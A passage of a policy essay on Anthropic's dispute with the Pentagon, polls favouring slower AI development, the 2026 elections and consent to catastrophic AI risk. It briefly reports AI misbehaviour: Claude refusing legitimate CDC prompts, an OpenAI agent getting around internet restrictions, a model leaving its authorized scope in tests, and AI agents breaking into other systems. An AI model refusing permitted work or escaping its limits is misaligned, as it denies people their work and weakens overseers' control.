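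The two courts also reviewed measures of different breadth. Lin reviewed a designation, the government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed the exclusion from Pentagon supply chains. Perhaps the refusal alone would have led to the exclusion, and the government imposed the other measures to punish Anthropic's public criticism.

The courts also disagreed about how much control Anthropic has over a model after delivery. Lin found it undisputed that the company cannot see, change or shut down Claude on the military's systems, and the government dropped its claim to the contrary. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the D.C. Circuit thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The D.C. Circuit also cited tasks that Claude had refused. The government's briefs in California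 relied on one such refusal, when Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The episode shows that a model can refuse legitimate government work, but not that the military's version would do so in battle.

Neither case dealt much with the people the two uses would affect. When the D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the designation, it weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war. That comparison left out the Americans who might come under surveillance.

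The California injunction is permanent, but Anthropic is still excluded from Pentagon work because the designation under section 4713 remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

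The full court had not announced a decision by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. A rehearing now looks a little less likely, because the court has since declined to revisit a ruling that let the administration expand fast-track deportations, according to Lotshaw (2026), in *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case*.

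### What the polls asked

Within just over two weeks, three polls asked Americans about the dispute. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, commissioned the first, Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026). It questioned 1,976 adults on 25 February, the day before Anthropic refused, so respondents were judging a threatened penalty rather than an actual one.

The second poll's sponsor was more involved in the dispute. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which sponsored the *National Tracking Poll* (2026), campaigns for AI safeguards. Its president had recently signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the designation, according to Rocco's *New Poll* (2026). Morning Consult questioned 2,200 adults for the poll. The third poll, Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), covered 1,541 registered voters.

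| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February, adults | May AI companies ban uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, or must they give the military full access? | May restrict 53%, full access 29% |
| 6–8 March, adults | What should the government do if a company refuses these two uses? | Negotiate limits 41%, compel the company 12%, ban it from business in the US 16%, not sure 31% |
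| 8–12 March, voters | Who decides if a company objects to certain military uses? | Company 42%, compromise 23%, military 17% |
| 8–12 March, voters | Anthropic or Hegseth? | Anthropic 47%, Hegseth 31%, not sure 21% |

Wording made a large difference even within the first survey. Asked whether companies have a responsibility to limit how people use their products, even if the government disagrees, 67% said yes. Support fell to 53% when the question named full military access as the alternative. Republican support fell from 65% to 43%, and Democratic support fell from 73% to 58%, though ITIF's press release described Democratic support as "largely steady". The release also claimed that 50% of Americans thought penalizing Anthropic would be government overreach. According to the pollster's memo, that figure covers only people who had heard of the dispute, and the figure for all respondents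 is 47%. Most respondents (56%) had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

The second poll left out the most obvious option, which was for the Pentagon to accept the refusal and buy from another company. That omission may help explain why 31% were unsure. The 16% who would ban Anthropic from all business in the United States wanted to go further than Trump's order. The 41% who wanted negotiations gave the two sides little guidance, since Anthropic and the Pentagon had already been negotiating for months.

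Change Research told voters that Anthropic's rules were meant to prevent misuse, while Hegseth thought companies must support national defence "without conditions". This description left out the Pentagon's best point, that it had asked only for lawful uses. Anthropic's lead might have been smaller if the question had included it. Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62% to 14%, although Change Research wrote that support for Anthropic held "across party lines". In the first poll, 39% of Republicans who knew of the dispute had called penalties overreach. Trump attacked the company between the two polls, which may have changed Republicans' views, but the questions are too different to be sure.

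The polls are much better evidence about the uses themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation asked about human control of lethal force in several ways, and support ranged from 57% to 75%. In the same survey, 62% said the government should not be allowed to use AI to continuously track Americans' communications and movements. By the test with two descriptions, the public wants these limits. It is less certain that the public wants companies to set them, because only the first poll showed a majority for that. Support for company limits also did not reflect much trust in companies. When Morning Consult asked whom people trusted most on AI decisions, 14% chose AI companies, 14% the military and 22% an independent review board.

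The pollsters surveyed the people at risk from domestic surveillance, an advantage that researchers lacked in the other disputes. They reached only some of those at risk from weapons. Voters from military families favoured Anthropic by 44% to 35%, but none of the pollsters asked foreigners who might live near a target.

### The case for the elected government

The government's argument about democratic accountability is better than Trump's post, which called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs". Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces. Congress funds the armed forces and can investigate them, and courts can punish soldiers who break the law. Voters did not elect Amodei and cannot remove him. When the Pentagon asks for all lawful uses, it offers to obey the limits that legislators and judges have set, but Anthropic wanted it to obey some of the company's own limits as well.

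The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* summarizes the only brief that an outside group filed for the government in the D.C. Circuit. The brief argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the people, and that a vendor who can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. After the April ruling, acting attorney general Todd Blanche similarly wrote, in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, that the military needs full access to Claude if it builds the model into sensitive systems.

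Suppose a warship uses a model to tell incoming missiles from decoys, and fifty objects will reach the ship in under a minute. No officer has time to approve each shot. If the developer has trained the model never to fire without approval, sailors may die because of a choice the company made a year earlier. Katsas raised a similar concern when he wrote that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If so, an officer under attack might have had to wait for Anthropic's permission.

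The problem gets worse as more suppliers claim the same right. If an operation depends on 20 suppliers and each has a 5% chance of objecting, independently of the others, the chance that at least one objects is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Some suppliers would have worse reasons than Anthropic's. A chip maker with factories in China might forbid the use of its products to defend Taiwan.

### Refusing is different from commanding

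Anthropic can accept most of this argument and still decline the contract. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. By refusing to sell, Anthropic leaves the Pentagon free to act without it, rather than dictating what the Pentagon may do. When Lin first blocked the government's measures in March, she wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

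The warship example also supports this reply. If Claude might fail to fire, the navy should not use it for missile defence, and Anthropic had told the Pentagon this. A tyre maker that warns customers not to drive above a certain speed is not commanding them. The Pentagon also tests each version of Claude before using it, and that version does not change afterwards. Tests can miss rare failures, but they can also miss them in a rival's unrestricted model.

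Some voters saw Anthropic's conduct differently. One told Change Research that the company was like a fork maker forbidding people to use its forks right-handed, though customers who disliked that rule could buy other forks. Another complained that Anthropic had accepted $200 million and then tried to say how the military could use its technology. But both prohibitions were in the original terms, which the Pentagon wanted to change.

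The distinction between buying elsewhere and punishing a supplier is harder to draw when a product is built into other products. Defence contractors also use Claude, so the Pentagon could cancel its own subscription and still depend on the model through a supplier's software. Michael told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms barred "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, which are what defence contractors do. That does not match Anthropic's later position in the talks, when, according to Lin's findings, it was refusing only two uses. Still, the Pentagon may reasonably tell contractors which components it will accept. Excluding Claude only from the Pentagon's own systems is close to buying elsewhere, but barring those contractors from using it in unrelated civilian work is a punishment.

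The dispute over "lawful" is harder to settle. Toh doubted that the two uses were lawful. If they were unlawful, the Pentagon would have given up nothing by writing the exceptions into the contract. If the uses were lawful, Amodei still had a reason to object, because he thought the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. The Pentagon's best answer is that someone has to interpret the contract, for example by deciding when the analysis of purchased data becomes "mass" surveillance, and that it did not want to argue about this with a supplier during an emergency. But that concern supports a precise definition or an agreed referee as much as it supports dropping the exception.

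The government's claim to democratic authority would be stronger if Congress had debated and approved these uses, but the demand came from the executive branch, through a memo and a contract clause. Daniel Castro of ITIF argued that "ad hoc standoffs" between the Pentagon and individual companies cannot settle such questions, and that if the military needs certain capabilities, legislators should debate them openly and write them into law. This criticism applies to both sides, since a gap in the law neither entitles the Pentagon to Anthropic's help nor gives Amodei a legislator's authority.

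Most outside briefs in the courts supported Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs for the company from former service secretaries, 149 former judges, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, the American Civil Liberties Union, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in their personal capacities. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians later urged the full court to rehear the case. The number of briefs is weak evidence of who is right, because several came from trade associations whose members fear the same treatment, and one can object to the government's methods without thinking that Anthropic should have refused. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, for example, mainly criticized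 the administration for incoherently threatening to treat Claude as both a security risk and indispensable.

### If the polls had favoured the Pentagon

Anthropic would have had the same right to refuse if the first poll had come out the other way, with 53% for full military access and 29% for letting companies restrict it. Its claim about reliability was about how Claude behaves, which can be checked by testing Claude but not by surveying the public. In the real poll, 75% said AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight, but few of them can have tested it. The objection to surveillance would also still hold, because a majority that expects the government to leave it alone cannot give up the privacy of the minority that the government would watch.

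Most Republicans did side with Hegseth, so their views provide a partial version of this test. Hardly anyone would conclude from that that Anthropic owed the Pentagon more cooperation in Republican states.

If hostile polls could not have taken away Anthropic's right to refuse, its supporters have to accept that friendly polls did not give it that right. Amodei was wise not to cite any. The actual polls are still relevant because Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people alone would decide the future of the armed forces, and no survey found more Americans in favor of unrestricted access than in favor of limits. Legislators can also use the polls to learn which limits voters want.

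The government's authority comes from an election, so it does not depend on the polls either. An elected government may sometimes do unpopular things, as Burke told the voters of Bristol. The 53% poll result therefore gave Anthropic no power to overrule Hegseth when he chose which AI to buy.

A statute would change Anthropic's position far more than a poll would. If Congress required AI companies to supply the military for every lawful purpose, Anthropic could challenge the law in court or stop selling the product, but continuing to refuse would mean disobeying a decision that legislators had made in public and voters could reverse. Disobeying might still be right, particularly if the surveillance violated people's rights, but it would need a stronger justification than a seller needs to turn down a customer.

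### If a rival supplies the same use

Given OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, Anthropic's refusal may have protected nobody. In July, OpenAI published principles that rule out mass domestic surveillance, the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions under its Pentagon contracts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On paper, these limits cover both of Anthropic's exceptions and add a third.

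If OpenAI's limits are real, the Pentagon accepted from one company roughly what it had called intolerable from another. That would help the people at risk, but it would badly weaken the claim that national security required unrestricted access. But the limits may be weaker than they sound. Hegseth's January memo required an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so OpenAI's exceptions might only restate what the law already forbids. In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", but he was a competitor who had just lost the business, so his word is not enough to settle the question. OpenAI's summary cannot settle it either, because the protection depends on how the contracts define "mass" and "direct" and on who checks compliance.

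Even if a rival agrees to everything, a refusal can delay deployment. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI surveillance programme would wrongly flag 10,000 Americans a year. If Anthropic refuses to supply it, there is an 80% chance that a rival will do so after six months and a 20% chance that nobody will. The refusal then spares an expected 6,000 people in the first year (0.8 × 5,000 + 0.2 × 10,000) and 2,000 in each later year. Most of the first-year benefit comes from the delay, which does lasting good only if Congress or the courts use the time to act. The same calculation applies to any soldiers the technology would have saved, who would go without its protection during the delay.

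A company may also have a reason to refuse that does not depend on the result. Someone who declines to drive a getaway car avoids taking part in the robbery even if the gang finds another driver. That is a sound reason for Anthropic to stay out of something it considers wrong, but it does not protect Americans from surveillance that uses a different model.

The refusal could make other companies more or less willing to refuse such terms themselves. It made public a negotiation that might otherwise have stayed private, and OpenAI, which published its own limits less than five months later, now backs legislation on the riskiest military uses. But other suppliers also saw what happened to Anthropic, which told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Anthropic, which went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion, could absorb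 that loss. A small company with one large government customer probably could not, and if the designation stands, such a company will have good reason to accept any terms the Pentagon proposes.

The two main defences of Anthropic, that its refusal protects people and that it gives the company no veto over the military, also conflict. The refusal protects many people only if rivals cannot easily replace Claude, and if nobody can replace it, the refusal comes much closer to the veto that Hegseth complained of. In February Hegseth said he had plenty of other vendors. By April the White House was discussing cooperation on Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and in May Michael called it "a separate national security moment". If Anthropic ever refuses the government a model that no competitor can match, it will no longer be able to answer that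 the Pentagon can use another vendor.

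## Public majorities for slower, stricter AI and governments that disagree

The Pentagon dispute was about two uses of one company's model. Governments and the public also disagree about how fast companies should develop AI and what they should have to show before releasing it. In polls from 2025 and 2026, most Americans and Britons wanted more caution than their governments required. Many of them fear that AI could cause a worldwide catastrophe, and if so, the affected population includes everyone.

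### What people told pollsters

In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters in May to choose between protecting the public and promoting innovation. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, gave Americans four options for what AI companies should do.

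Politico commissioned a survey of more than 2,000 adults in each of six countries on 13–15 September (Irtafax, 2026). The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the answers of the 2,064 Americans.

| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Fox News, May | What should regulation put first? | Protecting public interests 80%, promoting innovation 19% |
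| Politico, September (US) | Pause development to reduce risks, or continue for the benefits? | Pause 48%, continue 31%, don't know 22% |
| Quinnipiac, September | What should companies do? | Stop until someone can evaluate safety 30%, slow down 47% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Require independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | Support 86%, oppose 9% |

Wording matters most in questions about a pause. Nearly half of Politico's respondents chose a pause when the only alternative was continuing, but only 30% of Quinnipiac's wanted to stop when they could also choose slowing down. Many people who prefer a pause to continuing at full speed would apparently prefer a slowdown to either. Even in Politico's poll, more than half favoured a pause in only one country, Britain, where 50.8% did, with a margin of error of 2.2 points.

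The September polls followed weeks of alarming news, so some of the concern may fade. But the wish for stricter rules predates that news. Fox News ran its poll four months earlier, and in 2025 Gallup found that 80% of Americans wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share that had hardly changed since March.

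### Slowing down while staying ahead of China

A developer that tried to follow the polls would face contradictory demands. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), respondents to a CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,051 American adults on 16–18 September wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. Most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China, which it can't do while slowing down unless China slows down too.

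If people only want America to stay ahead, a short slowdown is possible. Suppose America is eight months ahead and halves its pace while China continues at full speed. The lead shrinks by half a month every month, falling to two months after a year and disappearing after 16 months. Until then, a government could give the public both the slowdown and the lead it asked for. Afterwards, it would have to choose between them or reach an agreement with China.

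Majorities can contradict one another even if every respondent is consistent, which philosophers call the discursive dilemma. This could happen, for example, with three groups of equal size if slowing down while staying ahead requires an agreement with China.

| Group | Slow down? | Stay ahead? | Rely on an agreement with China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | No | No |
| Second | No | Yes | No |
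| Third | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each group's policy is workable, but nobody can carry out the majority's three answers together. Real opinion may look a little like this. A Fox News poll found that 51% of voters favoured international coordination, while 49% preferred that the United States act independently.

It is more useful to ask people what they would give up for more caution. The Change Research poll cited earlier did this and found that most American voters wanted stricter rules even if the United States lost its lead. To Pontiki's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026) reports that in several of the six countries Politico polled, more people accepted than rejected falling behind if their own country developed AI more responsibly. But nearly half of those who had voted for Trump in 2024 said that the United States must not fall behind,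 even if staying ahead meant taking risks. People still tend to favour caution when told what it might require, but a large minority would rather take the risk.

### Preferences in seven countries

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Participants compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, gave authority to governments or technology companies, and applied nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random to estimate how much each affected people's choices.

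Participants chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, roughly 56% of the time versus 44%. They also favored government authority and international rules, each by about three points. The preference for safety looks much weaker here than in the Fox News poll, partly because participants could choose an innovation proposal for its other features.

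Respondents preferred safety in all seven countries, though in China the preference was not statistically significant. In five countries, they preferred international rules to national ones. The exceptions were the two countries whose agreement would matter most: China, where respondents preferred national rules, and the United States, where they had no clear preference.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach to AI fits public preferences less well than the Chinese or European Union approach, even among Americans. They are probably right about the general direction. But their participants judged short descriptions with three features, not actual laws, and someone who favours "safety" in the abstract may dislike a particular safety law. Participants with high incomes, good education and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than others. Officials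 mostly come from this group, so they may underestimate how much caution the public wants.

### Why expert optimism does not settle it

Governments might answer that the public overestimates the danger. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers from around the world in the summer of 2024. Only 9% thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an official 2023 survey. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) compared American voters with experts on 18 risks and found a similar gap. Voters considered the risks more likely and more serious than experts did, and they wanted slower development.

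Much of the disagreement in the first survey was about benefits. Researchers and the public both picked disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime as the three leading harms. But 36% of the public did not believe that AI would improve people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers.

Only 3% of the researchers named existential risk as their single greatest worry, but someone who worries most about malicious use can still fear extinction. The researchers also answered before the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into other organizations' systems. Only about 5% of the people invited completed the survey, so the results may overrepresent or underrepresent the most concerned researchers.

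Researchers' estimates of what AI can do should count for more than the public's, but some objections, such as those of San Francisco's taxi drivers, do not depend on these estimates. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

### What the American and British governments decided

President Trump rejected new guardrails in September 2026, saying they would help China. His concern deserves an answer, since American rules would not protect anyone from a dangerous Chinese system. But even his own voters did not clearly support his position, favouring a pause by 44% to 40% in Politico's poll. Among all adults in the AP-NORC survey, 67% disapproved of how he was handling AI.

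On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord that calls for each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

The administration also wants to stop states from regulating AI themselves. In 2025 some Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. That December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A single national standard would be easier for companies to follow than fifty different ones. But blocking state laws without passing a federal one leaves most Americans with fewer rules, when the polls suggest they want more.

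Labour, Britain's governing party, pledged in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", which the public seems to want. In late 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that favours regulation, surveyed 1,928 British adults. Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*, reports that 89% agreed that companies should not roll out AI products "until they are proved to be safe, even if this slows things down". Only 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries if that meant lighter rules. Hersey (2025), in *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates*, reports that the results appeared a day after the technology minister had in effect dismissed a general AI bill.

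The 89% figure probably overstates support for any real law. People tend to agree with statements a pollster reads to them, and nobody can prove that a product is completely safe. But a fairer question would have to lower the figure by almost 40 points to remove the majority.

British policy has since become stricter, at least in what ministers say. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that his plans contained no new power, timetable or duty for developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The same month, the government proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*).

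On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the four guardrails he wants: human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and confidence that AI serves good purposes. Burnham hopes other governments will agree to them during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that dedicated British legislation will come only after that.

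That order makes some sense, because foreign companies build most of the leading models and a British law cannot easily control what they do in California. But the Ada Lovelace Institute had asked about rolling out products, and Britain can decide what companies may sell to its own residents without waiting for the G20.

### What developers did, and the reasons they gave

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to having such evaluators, and Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. In a November sequel, Amodei proposed principles for legislation, including audits and measures to manage the pace of frontier development, according to IBTimes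 UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*.

Some companies also paused training or held back models. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, then paused training of its most capable models in September after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Meta delayed a model over safety and security concerns. But Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, the following week.

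The reported reasons for these pauses were what the models had done or might do, not public demand for a slower pace. OpenAI could hardly have learned from a poll that its agent had escaped a filter, so it was right to act on the technical evidence. But it also kept the decision to restart, saying it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so many would presumably want someone else to make that judgement.

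Public opinion had a clearer effect on the industry's election spending. Super PACs are American political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums. Leading the Future, a super PAC network that favours national rules over state ones, had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First Action, a rival group that wants more government oversight, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

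*AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarizes an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two biggest networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries and then largely stopped. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. The Intercept attributes the retreat to public hostility towards AI and data centres, though Leading the Future itself had said its money went further in primaries.

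Many of the advertisements did not mention AI, the issue that had motivated the donors. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes one that praised an Oregon congresswoman for standing up to drug companies. If she won because voters liked that, her victory would not show whether they wanted lighter rules for AI.

### AI in the November 2026 elections

On 3 November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress. The journalist Casey Newton thinks voters gave the party a mandate to rein in AI companies and data centres, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, though other reports say the question also covered AI. Voters also approved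 limits on data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

That is a strong mandate against data centres, but a weaker one for slowing frontier AI. In August, the survey researchers writing in Talking Points Memo had asked 1,000 Americans why they opposed a data centre nearby. Answering in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity or water. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its makers. A resident who fears for the town's water supply may be satisfied if the company builds in the next state, which would not slow AI.

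Voters were also angry about prices, corruption and the war with Iran. A vote for a Democrat did not necessarily express confidence in the party's AI policy, since about four in ten Americans in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on AI. Still, the results suggest that fear of China sways fewer voters than some Republicans had hoped. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes said that "'beat China' did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to."

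The new Congress meets in January 2027. Democratic committee leaders in the House have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable standards and independent audits before release. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause on advanced AI development. Trump, who can veto bills, wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will hold 55 seats, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). Congress is now unlikely to override state laws, but new federal limits are far from certain.

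### How a party can win while most voters reject its policies

Elections in the United States and Britain have not settled how much AI risk the public accepts. Americans elected a president in 2024 who rejects new limits and a Congress in 2026 that seems to want them. In Britain, the winning party promised binding rules but has not introduced them. A developer that wants to obey the voters would still have to choose which American election to follow, and whether to follow the British party's manifesto or its policy in office.

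In 1902 the political scientist Moisei Ostrogorski criticized parties for making voters accept a whole bundle of policies. Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt later named a paradox after him. Suppose five voters each choose the party they agree with on more issues. The table shows which party each voter agrees with on each issue.

| Voter | AI rules | Taxes | Immigration | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
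| A | Y | X | X | X |
| B | X | Y | X | X |
| C | X | X | Y | X |
| D | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| E | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Majority | Y, 3 to 2 | Y, 3 to 2 | Y, 3 to 2 | X, 3 to 2 |

Party X wins an election among five voters, even though most of them prefer party Y's policy on each of the three issues. Voters A, B and C choose X because each likes two of its policies and dislikes only one, which is different for each voter. D and E prefer Y on every issue, so three of the five voters support Y's policy each time.

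With more voters and issues, the result can be even more extreme. If X wins just over half the votes, and its supporters agree with it on just over half the issues, only about a quarter of all voters (0.5 × 0.5) may support its position on any issue.

Nobody has shown that this happened across American policy as a whole, but many of Trump's supporters resemble voter A on AI. In 2026, more of his 2024 voters wanted to pause AI development than to continue it.

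### Why the winner may still be right to govern

Voter A may not care much about AI. If taxes affect her far more, she got the government she wanted, and it would be odd to call the result undemocratic. This is a good defence of party X's right to govern, but it doesn't mean that A approved of its AI policy. She thought another issue was more important, and she may change her mind about which matters more, as some voters apparently did between 2024 and 2026.

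A stronger reply is that governments face trade-offs. Their policies have to work together, but separate majorities may demand policies that can't be combined. The polls on slowing down and staying ahead of China are an example. A party that offers one workable package may serve the public better than a government that tries to follow every majority. But independent safety tests don't obviously conflict with the public's other demands, and 86% of Americans in Quinnipiac's poll supported requiring independent standards after hearing that this might slow development.

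Representatives also have a duty to use their own judgement, as Burke argued. A president receives intelligence about Chinese AI that no poll respondent has seen, and he may know that a pause would be dangerous. But he should explain his decision to the people he overrules, and the decision has to be his. An accord that no court can enforce leaves much of the judgement to the companies that signed it, so a company that defends itself by citing the government's judgement may be relying mostly on its own.

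An election gives officials the authority to make rules about AI that companies have to obey. But its result is poor evidence that voters have accepted every risk the officials left unregulated.

### Whether a government can consent for everyone

This matters most when the possible harm is catastrophic. In the six countries Politico polled, between 55% and 65% of adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Their answers don't measure the actual probability, only how much people fear it. But a company that also believes its work carries some such risk needs a justification for exposing other people to it.

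Requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, and nobody could drive if every pedestrian had one. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly meets this test, because pedestrians also benefit from ambulances and delivery vans, and the law requires drivers to carry insurance and punishes reckless driving.

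Frontier AI only partly meets this condition. A new cancer drug might help people everywhere, and some patients will die if it arrives late. They deserve as much attention as the people who fear a catastrophe, and a man with a year to live might reasonably accept a risk that his healthy daughter would refuse. But the company's owners would keep much of the profit, and people outside the company have little control over how much danger it creates. The threat of lawsuits ordinarily deters careless companies, but that remedy would also fail, because after a large enough catastrophe there might be no company left to pay victims, or nobody left to sue it.

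Permission from the American government does not amount to consent from everyone at risk, because Americans are about 4% of the world's population. Even a unanimous vote in the United States would leave the other 96% without a say. Narayan made this point for Britain when he said that if the British state cannot meaningfully control the technologies it depends on, "neither can the people that it represents."

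Federal permission is also weaker for frontier models than for robotaxis. California's regulators examined Waymo's cars and issued permits that they could withdraw. No federal law requires a comparable permit for a frontier model, so a company may often release one because nobody has forbidden it. The company's claim to have permission would be stronger if an independent regulator had tested the model, published its reasons for allowing the release and kept the power to stop it. A national regulator still could not consent on behalf of people abroad, but they would at least know who had accepted the risk and why, and their governments could object.

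### If a less careful rival takes the lead

A company that accepts all this can still argue that stopping or slowing down would make matters worse, because a less careful competitor may build the dangerous system first. This argument is serious and can be correct.

Suppose two companies are racing and only the first to finish creates a risk of catastrophe. In this example, with invented figures, the more careful company has a 60% chance of finishing first if it keeps its current pace. If it slows down, its own system becomes safer, but its chance of finishing first falls to 20%.

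| | Careful company finishes first | Risk from careful company | Risk from rival | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps going | 60% | 2% | 10% | 5.2% |
| It slows, and the rival does not change | 20% | 1% | 10% | 8.2% |
| It slows, and the rival takes more care | 20% | 1% | 5% | 4.2% |

Slowing down increases the danger if the rival carries on as before, but reduces it if the rival uses the extra time to be more careful. In this example, slowing down does more good than harm if it lowers the rival's risk from 10% to below 6.25%. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how competitors will respond. Altman's promise to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators suggests that some may follow, while Zuckerberg's response suggests that others may not.

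Companies are badly placed to make this calculation themselves, because nearly every developer can believe it is the careful one, and if all of them do, none will slow down. A company could reduce the problem by publicly promising to slow down if named competitors do the same, and by letting outsiders check. Competition law may limit what rivals can agree among themselves, which is another reason to involve governments.

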